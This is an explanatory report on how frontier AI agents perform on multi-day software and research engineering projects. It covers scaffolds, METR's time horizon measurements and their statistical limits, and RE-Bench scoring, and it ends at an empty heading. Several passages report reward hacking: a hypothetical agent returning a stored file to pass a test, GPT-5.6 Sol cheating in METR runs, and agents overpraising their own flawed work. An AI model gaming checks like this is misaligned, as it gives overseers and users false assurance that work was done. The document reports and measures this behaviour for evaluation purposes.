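# How frontier AI models perform on multi-day software and research engineering projects

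## What a multi-day project asks of an engineer and of an AI agent

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of them take in text and images and produce text, including computer code. To get longer work out of such a model, developers run it as an agent: a language model in a loop that issues commands, reads the results and decides its next step. Agents already complete many short programming tasks. Whether they can carry a software or research engineering project through days of work as well as a skilled engineer does is a separate matter. (Research engineering is the building and running of the experiments behind new AI models.)

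Employers have an interest in the answer. So do people who study the risks of AI, because an agent that could do days of research engineering without help might speed up the development of its own successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) argues that AI laboratories should have to publish measurements of that process, and includes some of OpenAI's own. In the same week, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Results in this field become outdated within months, so a finding means little without the name of the model tested.

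### Four days on one request

As a hypothetical but ordinary example, a support manager at a billing software company writes to the engineers on Monday morning that exports are slow again and asks if somebody could have a look. An engineer who has been on the team for three years takes the task.

She spends Monday asking questions and writes no code. When she asks which exports are the problem, she learns that the complaints come from five large customers, so she calls one. Its accountants don't mind waiting, but the download fails after a few minutes, and they need the file by eight o'clock on the first of the month. They need an export that finishes overnight and reaches them, so a faster one would not have helped them much.

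Then she reads and finds that the company already has a queue for background jobs, and that a colleague tried to move exports onto it a year ago and gave up. She learns why from an old chat thread. The code that decides which rows a user may see works only while that user has a web page open. By evening she has a one-page plan. The export will run on the queue, the permission check will move with it, and the customer will get a link by e-mail. She asks the head of security whether that is allowed, and the answer is yes, as long as the link expires within a day.

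On Tuesday she builds it, and it works for a small account. On Wednesday she tries it on a copy of the largest customer's data, and the job runs out of memory. She changes it to write the file in pieces, but then the totals in the last row are wrong, because the old code added them up in memory. She fixes the totals, and two runs in five produce duplicate rows. She spends the afternoon finding out why. The queue restarts any job that runs for more than thirty minutes, a setting she accepted on Tuesday without much thought, and the second copy of the job writes into the same file as the first.

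On Thursday a colleague reviews the change. He asks her to delete her new e-mail function, because the company already has one, and to move an unrelated tidy-up into a separate change. He also asks her to add a test for the permission check, because a mistake there would show one customer another customer's bills. She revises the code, he approves it, and she merges it into the shared version everybody works from.

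This work includes a short coding task: rewriting one function so that it saves rows in batches, with a test to check whether it works. The rest of the week is different because nobody wrote down what the job was, some of the information she needed was only in people's heads or in a chat archive, and a choice made on Tuesday caused a fault on Wednesday. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes real workplaces in similar terms: tasks are connected to other tasks, goals shift while people work, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did the job well.

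The work in a multi-day project has to be connected as well as long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. It describes a truly long task as something close to the engineer's Wednesday, with debugging in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

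The time the job takes also depends on how much context the engineer has. This engineer took four days because she knew the queue, the product and whom to ask. An equally skilled contractor in his first week might need eight. A claim that an agent matches "a skilled engineer" can refer to a high-context worker like her or a low-context one like him.

### How an agent does the work

A language model can open files and run programs only through the software around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools for actions such as reading a file, editing it, running a command or operating a web browser. The model replies with a call to one of these tools. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the output to the record of the run, and sends the record back for the next step. A long job may take thousands of such rounds. Anthropic's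 Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for coding.

Many engineers call the same thing a "harness". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "agent" for only the model and its prompts, while METR and most others include the harness. The survey separates them because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a test of an agent always tests the harness too.

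All the information a model uses about the job so far has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. This is measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. The *GPT-6.2 Astra* entry in the software directory TrustList lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's newest model, of which 922,000 can be input. That input limit is nearly 700,000 English words, at the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token. But source files, error messages and test output all go into the same window, and a four-megabyte log file would roughly fill it. *Building an internal agent*, one engineer's working notes, points out that a model with a window of about the same size can still run out of space. The agent then has to give up or condense the text in its window.

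Scaffolds usually shrink the agent's context by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. How well this works depends on the summary. If Tuesday's summary of the export job leaves out the thirty-minute setting, then on Wednesday the agent sees duplicate rows and has no record of the cause in its context, though it can find the setting again by looking for it.

An alternative to compaction is to empty the context window and start a fresh agent from a handover file. An engineer at Anthropic compared the two methods in a post that InfoQ (2026) covered in April. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the perceived limit of its window. Compaction did not fix this, so the engineer used resets. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the engineer tried, mostly did not stop early, so the engineer removed the resets.

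Written notes carry the job across such breaks. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) likens an agent's sessions to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In the post's design, one agent sets up the project on the first run, and a coding agent then advances it a little in each session and leaves clear records for the next. According to *Long-running Agents*, an overview for programmers, a short script and a single data file are enough for a working version. Notes are still a poor substitute for what the engineer had after three years. Chen and colleagues argue that the length of a task, the size of a model's context window and the persistence of information between sessions are independent of each other, so a system with an enormous window may still start every session with no memory of the last. The two common explanations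 for agents' trouble with long projects are missing memory and small chances of error that add up over many steps.

People also run several agents at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that by the late summer of 2026, a growing number of OpenAI researchers had four or more working simultaneously. Agents can also divide a single job by role, as the Anthropic engineer's three agents did. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It deliberately left out technical detail, because an error there would have spread into everything built on it. A generator wrote the code one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would, and sent the feature back if it fell below a threshold on any criterion. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator exchanged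 files to agree on what would count as done. For one feature of a game-making program, they listed 27 criteria.

This design covers Tuesday's and Wednesday's work well and Thursday's fairly well, but it omits most of Monday's. The planner had nobody to call, so it wrote a plausible specification, whereas the engineer had found out what was actually required. A scaffold could in principle give an agent e-mail and a list of colleagues, but most tests of agents don't involve other people.

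These designs also become outdated as models improve. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the feature-by-feature structure and had the evaluator check the work only once, at the end, reasoning that each part of a scaffold is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone.

### Checks, cheating and human baselines

The evaluator in that design takes the place of a verifier, an automatic check of whether the work succeeded, such as a test suite or a score. Short coding tasks usually come with one. An agent can run a verifier during the job and correct itself, developers use verifiers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and evaluators use them to score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review,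 reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear.

When no verifier exists, having the model grade its own work is a poor substitute. The Anthropic engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it would find real faults but approve the work anyway.

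An agent can satisfy a verifier without doing the intended work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR also calls it cheating. Suppose the export job came with a test requiring the largest account's file to be ready within ten minutes. An agent could store a finished copy of that file and return it whenever the test ran. METR searches its runs for such tricks with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people look at the suspicious runs before METR settles the score.

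Interpreting a score also requires a human baseline, which is the time or score that paid human experts reached on the same task. METR's experts are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The experts have little prior context for the task, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long someone who knew the project would take. If the guess about the contractor is right, a "four-day task" on this scale would take the engineer with the exports about two days.

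METR's tasks also differ from an engineer's. Witkin's hostile essay *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. A machine can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or carry severe consequences for a mistake. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

### Four ways to fall short of a skilled engineer

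To say that agents are "below" a skilled engineer can mean at least four things.

An agent can be less reliable than an engineer. Ten runs of one agent on the export job might give six good files and four with missing rows, while the engineer would hardly ever lose a row. METR's time horizons are the most directly relevant measure. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts a model will complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the agent itself runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

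The agent may reach its limit sooner than the engineer. It may do as well as she does in the first two hours and then stop improving, while her work gets better on each of the four days. Testing for this requires giving both of them more time and tracking their scores, as RE-Bench does with AI agents and human experts on research engineering tasks.

A reviewer may also judge the agent's work to be worse. For example, its export might run and pass every test, but the colleague might refuse to merge it because it adds a second e-mail function and leaves the permission check untested. The best evidence on this comes from studies in which software maintainers review agents' code.

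The agent may also be worse than an engineer at choosing what to do. For example, it might make the export three times faster, in clean code, but still leave the accountants without their file at eight. Open-ended research questions test this ability, and laboratories' records of which tasks their researchers still do themselves provide further evidence. OpenAI divides its own difficulties in a similar way. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment, software quality, experiment planning and reliability as separate problems.

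These shortcomings need different remedies. Low reliability is the easiest to tolerate, because repeated attempts can compensate for it. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of succeeding at least once in four tries, provided that the tries fail independently and a verifier can pick out the good one. Neither condition is guaranteed. If the model lacks something the task needs, all four runs will fail. Repetition does little for the other three shortcomings. Running an agent four times on the wrong job won't get the right job done, and a test suite that doesn't detect the duplicate function will pass it every time.

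Some evidence mixes all four. In a randomized trial that times developers with and without AI tools, an hour spent repairing an agent's work counts the same whatever was wrong with the work. Large software builds have the same drawback, though their failures are often easier to diagnose.

### The models and their dates

Eight models recur in the evidence. Studies take months to run and publish, so a model's age matters more than the paper's date. Lee gives the release months for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* dates the first Astra to September 2026. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects. For Claude Mythos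 Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, the table gives the month METR published a measurement, so the models are at least that old.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months before GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024; revised version under the same name, October 2024 | 29 (revised version: 25) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 15 |
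| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | by May 2026 | at least 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | by June 2026 | at least 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 17, 2026 | 0 |

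## METR's time horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability

Low reliability has been measured for longer than the other three ways that models fall short of a skilled engineer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, expressed in human working time, because models were improving quickly on benchmarks and nobody could say what the scores meant for real work. METR has since measured many models this way, but it lacks the capacity to measure every release.

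### From timed tasks to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR released in January 2026, starts with a pool of 228 tasks. According to a March 2026 METR post on the statistics, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five are research engineering problems from RE-Bench. The other 66 are short software tasks, the easiest of which take a person about a second.

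Next, METR sets the length of each task to its human baseline, which is the geometric mean of the times taken by testers who completed it. If three testers finish in two, three and nine hours, the task counts as 3.8 hours long. A fourth tester who gives up after five hours doesn't change this figure. If nobody has tried a task, or everyone who tried it failed, a METR researcher estimates the time.

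The agent then makes several independent runs at every task. METR reports six runs per task on its measurements page and typically eight in the March post. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Twenty variants of the same puzzle together count for about as much as four and a half unrelated tasks.

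Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. METR chooses h and β to fit the curve as closely as possible to the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steep the curve is, with each doubling of a task's length multiplying the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^(−β).

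An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The 80% horizon is therefore the value of t at which β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, and rearranging gives

50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 2^(ln 4/β)

With a steep curve the two horizons lie close together, and with a shallow one they lie far apart. (METR's March post uses natural logarithms. Its β is then about 1.44 times as large and the ratio becomes 4^(1/β), but the horizons are the same.)

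In the March post, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio between the two is a little over 10, which makes β about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. On this curve, its chance of success falls gradually, from 91% on a 15-minute task to 81% at one hour, 66% at four hours and 56% at eight.

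### What a manager can do with each figure

Suppose a task would take an engineer eight hours. An agent tries it first, then the engineer spends an hour checking the result and does the task herself if the agent has failed. If the agent has a 50% chance of success, the engineer's expected time is one hour of checking plus half of eight hours, or five hours in total. This saves an average of three hours per task. With an 80% chance of success, the expected time falls to 2.6 hours.

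Suppose instead that nobody checks the agent's work, and each unnoticed failure later takes forty hours to repair. At 80% reliability, the expected repair time is eight hours per task, which is as long as the engineer would have needed to do the task, so the agent saves no time. At 50% reliability, the expected repair time is twenty hours. The 50% horizon is therefore a guide to which tasks are worth trying under supervision, while even the 80% horizon may overstate the length of tasks worth delegating when nobody checks the work.

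A company that runs agents unattended might want 95% or 99% reliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes and a 99% horizon of about twenty seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the ones it publishes.

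A 50% success rate can also mean either that an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks or that it succeeds at every task half of the time. METR found something in between when it looked at GPT-5, whose 50% horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model passed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

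This weakens the case for trying again. The 94% chance of at least one success in four tries applies only to the third of tasks with mixed results. Including the third that GPT-5 always passes, it would solve about 65% of all tasks within four tries, and more retries would not raise that share much beyond two thirds.

The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, more than three times the figure for Opus 4.6. When METR added the model to its page on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the model's 50% horizon was presumably at least 16 hours. If it was exactly 16, it was only a third longer than Opus 4.6's. A manager would care more about the 80% horizon in this case, because it grew from about an hour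 to half a working day.

### The limits of Time Horizon 1.1

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Anticipating this, METR had more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, in its January release. But it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others, and no task was longer than 30 hours.

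Opus 4.6 came out in February and solved some of the hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. The high end is over twice the length of the longest task, so it reflects the shape of the fitted curve more than the model's performance. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Her colleague David Rein wrote in a post that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The January interval for GPT-5, a weaker model that failed plenty of tasks, was narrower, at about two to eight hours.

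METR also made a mistake in fitting the curve. Until March 3, 2026, its procedure penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization, which statisticians use to keep a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The penalty flattened every curve slightly. Strong models pass most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve through their results reaches 50% at a longer task length, and METR overestimated their 50% horizons. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while 80% horizons generally rose.

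Failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve in the same way. A curve steep enough to fit Opus 4.6's results on long tasks would predict near-certain success on tasks of a minute or two, but agents occasionally fail these. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success heavily penalizes the fit, so the fitting procedure makes the curve shallower. To measure this effect, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as passes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

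METR also analyzed the data in several other reasonable ways, and the table shows how these change the time horizon estimates for Opus 4.6. Some of the figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages that METR reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
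| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h | over 2 h | about 4 |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 5 |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min | 8 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5 |

The adjustment for noise accounts for uncertainty in METR's human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its testers fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they look, because tasks whose times are too high are more likely to end up among the longest. METR's best guess is that this noise inflates the 50% horizons of the leading models by a fair amount, but it can't rule out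 that the effect is zero or that the true figures are 60% lower.

The private tasks matter because METR has published about 15% of its suite, and a developer could in theory train on those tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that Opus 4.6 is very good at optimization problems. Even if so, a handful of the 228 tasks changed the model's estimated 50% horizon by hours.

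All the alternatives in the table give a 50% horizon below the published 12 hours, though still within METR's confidence interval. A horizon somewhere between 5 and 12 hours is a fairer reading of the evidence.

The ratio between the two horizons is just as uncertain. When METR fitted all the models with one shared slope, the curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than any of the alternatives, including the standard method. Much of the variation in slope between models is therefore probably noise. This noise probably affects the tenfold gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.6, and may also affect the much narrower gap for Mythos Preview. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is a safer rule of thumb than the ratio for any single model.

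The software around the model mattered less. In January, METR moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models in both setups, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. For o3, the horizon was 94 minutes in the old setup and 78 in Inspect, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the tasks.

### When the model cheats

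Time horizons depend on what counts as a pass, which better statistics can't settle. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

A model's time horizon is longer if cheating runs count as successes rather than failures. The difference is small for models that rarely cheat, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it was a factor of about 25.

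Either choice leaves something out. In the export example, the agent that stores a finished file and returns it whenever the test runs has failed anybody who wants the job done, because the customer still has no working export. But this doesn't show that the agent was unable to do the job, since it might have written a proper export if someone had blocked the shortcut. A manager should use the lowest of the three figures, because she would get the shortcuts along with the work. Someone studying what a model might be capable of under better supervision has reason to look at the higher ones. Even then, 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it can't measure work that the model completed.

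### The November 2026 suite

METR needed longer tasks, so it introduced a new suite, TH2, with a report that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America, TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR's report covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and development.

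The best models now have time horizons of about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The Information names GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and says that the length of the tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment.

Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the working-week figure. METR's headline figures have always been 50% horizons, and if this is one too, the rule of thumb from the older suite would put the 80% horizon at about one working day. An estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models from the research group Epoch AI, is similar. Naam explains that in METR's data, a model's 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. His comparisons imply 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours for recent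 models from OpenAI and Google. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because this method relies on METR's older measurements. Naam thinks such figures greatly overstate what agents achieve on the laboratories' real research tasks.

The export job is about 64 hours long on METR's scale, where the contractor's eight days are a better guide than the experienced engineer's four. That is longer than a horizon of one working week, although the engineer's four days would fit within it. With a 40-hour horizon and the shared slope, GPT-6 Astra would have about a 40% chance of finishing the job, assuming somebody had already done Monday's work and written down what the customer needs.

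The length of these tasks makes it harder to measure how long they take people. To time three people on one forty-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of expert work, and it gets no usable time from anyone who gives up. METR already relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. By its own measure of the noise, about half of the estimates there were wrong by a factor of two or more. If the estimates for the new tasks are no better, many tasks estimated at forty hours would take a person less than twenty hours or more than eighty.

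A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. In January, METR calculated doubling times of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new figure confirms that progress is much faster than the long-run average, but shows no sign of further acceleration in 2026.

Small differences between these numbers don't mean much, because changing the tasks alone can produce them. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the new tasks, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes these changes to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the added tasks.

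This pace has surprised even people who follow the measurements closely. On January 14, 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If the press accounts of the November report are right, the longest horizon had reached the top of her forecast range six weeks before the end of the year.

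### Objections to the graph

METR's time horizon graph has strongly influenced how people think about AI. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of very powerful AI, called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to such systems. He says many people who share the graph take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased group of people.

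METR concedes much of the first point on its page. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks. In fields other than software, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Some of its staff have complained about how people use the graph. Sydney Von Arx, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, said that people were reading too much into it in a number of ways.

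A time horizon of one working week on METR's tasks is evidence that agents can now do much longer technical tasks than they could a year ago, provided that the task is clearly specified and a machine can check the result. That result gives no reason to think an agent can take over an employee's week of work. Witkin's first objection weakens forecasts based on the graph more than it weakens the graph itself.

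METR's answer about its human testers is less complete. It points out that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests they are capable but doesn't show that their times are typical. The testers also lacked context, so METR's horizons probably overstate what agents can do compared with an engineer who knows the project.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted in late November, recalculates METR's results without treating the human times as exactly known, which gives an idea of how much errors in those times could matter. The post is new and pseudonymous, and the author says AI wrote practically all of the code, so the numbers need checking, but they are in line with METR's own analysis of the noise.

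Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in those times would have a larger effect. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as one tester usually differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be 5 hours or 28.

The reanalysis also accounted for people who tried a task and failed. METR averages only the times of those who succeeded, which underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This partly offsets the noise adjustment in METR's March post, which lowered the 50% horizons of the newest models.

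The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all human times are too long by the same factor, all horizons are too long by that factor, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error amounts to a little over four months of progress. An error of that size is a minor problem for predicting when agents will reach a certain level, but a serious one for a manager deciding today whether to give an agent a two-day task.

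METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also bias the doubling time. Those testers would have finished faster than typical experts, making the hard tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. The horizons of the newest models, which depend most on hard tasks, would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than the graph suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

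## RE-Bench: research engineering against experts given eight hours

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) to compare how agents' and people's work improves with more time. METR's time horizons don't show this directly because they are based on passes and failures. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench in November 2024, with the results of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

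RE-Bench has seven environments. Each gives the participant a computer, a starting solution that works badly or slowly, and a measure of quality to improve as much as possible before time runs out.

| Environment | Job | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model, without changing the result | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics processor | Running time |
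| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Prediction error |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Plan a large training run from small experiments | Quality of the plan, hidden until the end |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, using only a few permitted operations | Prediction error |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions | How often a judge model prefers its answers |
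| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write software that helps an older model solve programming contest problems | Share of problems solved |

### Planning a training run and speeding up a sum

The Scaling Law Experiment asks for a decision that AI companies face before every large training run. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Trying every combination at full size would cost too much, so researchers train many small models and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. A common one is

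L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its size, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researcher estimates. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The researcher can use the formula to predict which size gives the lowest error.

In one RE-Bench task, the participant's experiments may use at most a fiftieth of the computation of the run being planned. Suppose the best model size grows with the square root of computation. The best model for fifty times the computation is then about seven times larger. A participant who misreads noisy results and estimates an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 will recommend a model more than ten times larger, which is nearly 50% too big. Nothing in the environment reveals the mistake, because this is the only task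 that hides the score from the participant.

In Optimize a Kernel, participants get feedback within moments. They have to write a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of calculations at once. The kernel must compute a prefix sum, or list of running totals. For the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, the running totals are 3, 4, 8, 9.

Each total depends on the one before, so the obvious method goes through the list one number at a time and leaves most of the GPU idle. A faster method splits the list in two and computes running totals for both halves at once, which gives 3, 4, 8, 9 and 5, 14, 16, 22. It then adds 9, the total of the first half, to every total in the second half. A real kernel does this with many blocks and is also designed to move each number in and out of memory as few times as possible. The participant can time a version, change it and time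 it again.

### How the scores work

Seconds and prediction errors don't average well, so RE-Bench converts every result to a common scale on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong human-written reference solution scores 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

For the two speed tasks, the result in this formula is the logarithm of the running time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives figures for Optimize LLM Foundry, where the original script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 94. A script that takes 168 seconds would score 0.5, because going from 300 to 168 is the same proportional speed-up as going from 168 to 94. Participants who beat the reference solution score above 1.

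Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of the experts' attempts scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1. A typical expert therefore scores well below 1 in eight hours.

### What "32 hours" means

RE-Bench measures performance within a time budget, which the tester can split into separate attempts. Under best-of-k scoring, the participant makes k attempts and only the highest score counts. An agent with a 32-hour budget could make four attempts of eight hours, 16 of two hours or 64 of half an hour.

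In one such test, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), agents made 24 two-hour attempts at each task. Google then drew many random samples of 16 attempts, or 32 hours in total, and recorded the best score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment it used the average score instead, because agents can't see their scores on that task and so can't pick out their best attempt.

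The experts' 32-hour results come from the same method, using four attempts of eight hours each. Suppose ten experts try one environment and score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. Their average after eight hours is 0.55. Across the 210 possible groups of four attempts, the best score in each group averages 1.05. A chart would show the human score rising from 0.55 at eight hours to 1.05 at 32, although nobody worked for more than eight hours.

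This is a fair way to compare an agent with a company that can put four engineers on the same problem and keep the best result. It gives little evidence of what one engineer would achieve in four days. She would start the second day with everything she had learned on the first, whereas each of the four experts began from the same starting solution. She might also spend all four days on a bad idea that three other people would have avoided. RE-Bench can't show which effect is larger.

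### The results in 2024

The best agents of 2024, which ran on the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The two-hour result somewhat overstates the agents' ability relative to the experts'. The experts had planned for an eight-hour day, and a person who spends the first ninety minutes reading code and setting up experiments has few results after two hours. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people.

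The agents also knew a lot. One wrote a kernel in Triton, a specialized language for GPU programming, that ran faster than any of the experts' kernels. This was the best of many attempts, but in a task like this one, a company would need only the best kernel and could find it by timing them all.

Wijk and colleagues give several reasons why people gained more from extra time. Agents tended to hold on to wrong assumptions even when their own results contradicted them. They managed the machine poorly, for instance by leaving old processes running that used up the GPU's memory and then misreading the resulting errors. They also seldom built on their earlier progress in a run, while the experts spent their first hours learning how the problem worked and their later hours applying what they had learned. The engineer with the slow exports did something similar when she traced her duplicate rows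 to a setting she had accepted the day before.

That was the clearest early evidence that agents reach their limit sooner than people do. But it covers only the first eight hours of work, and the models tested are now two years old.

### Scores since 2024

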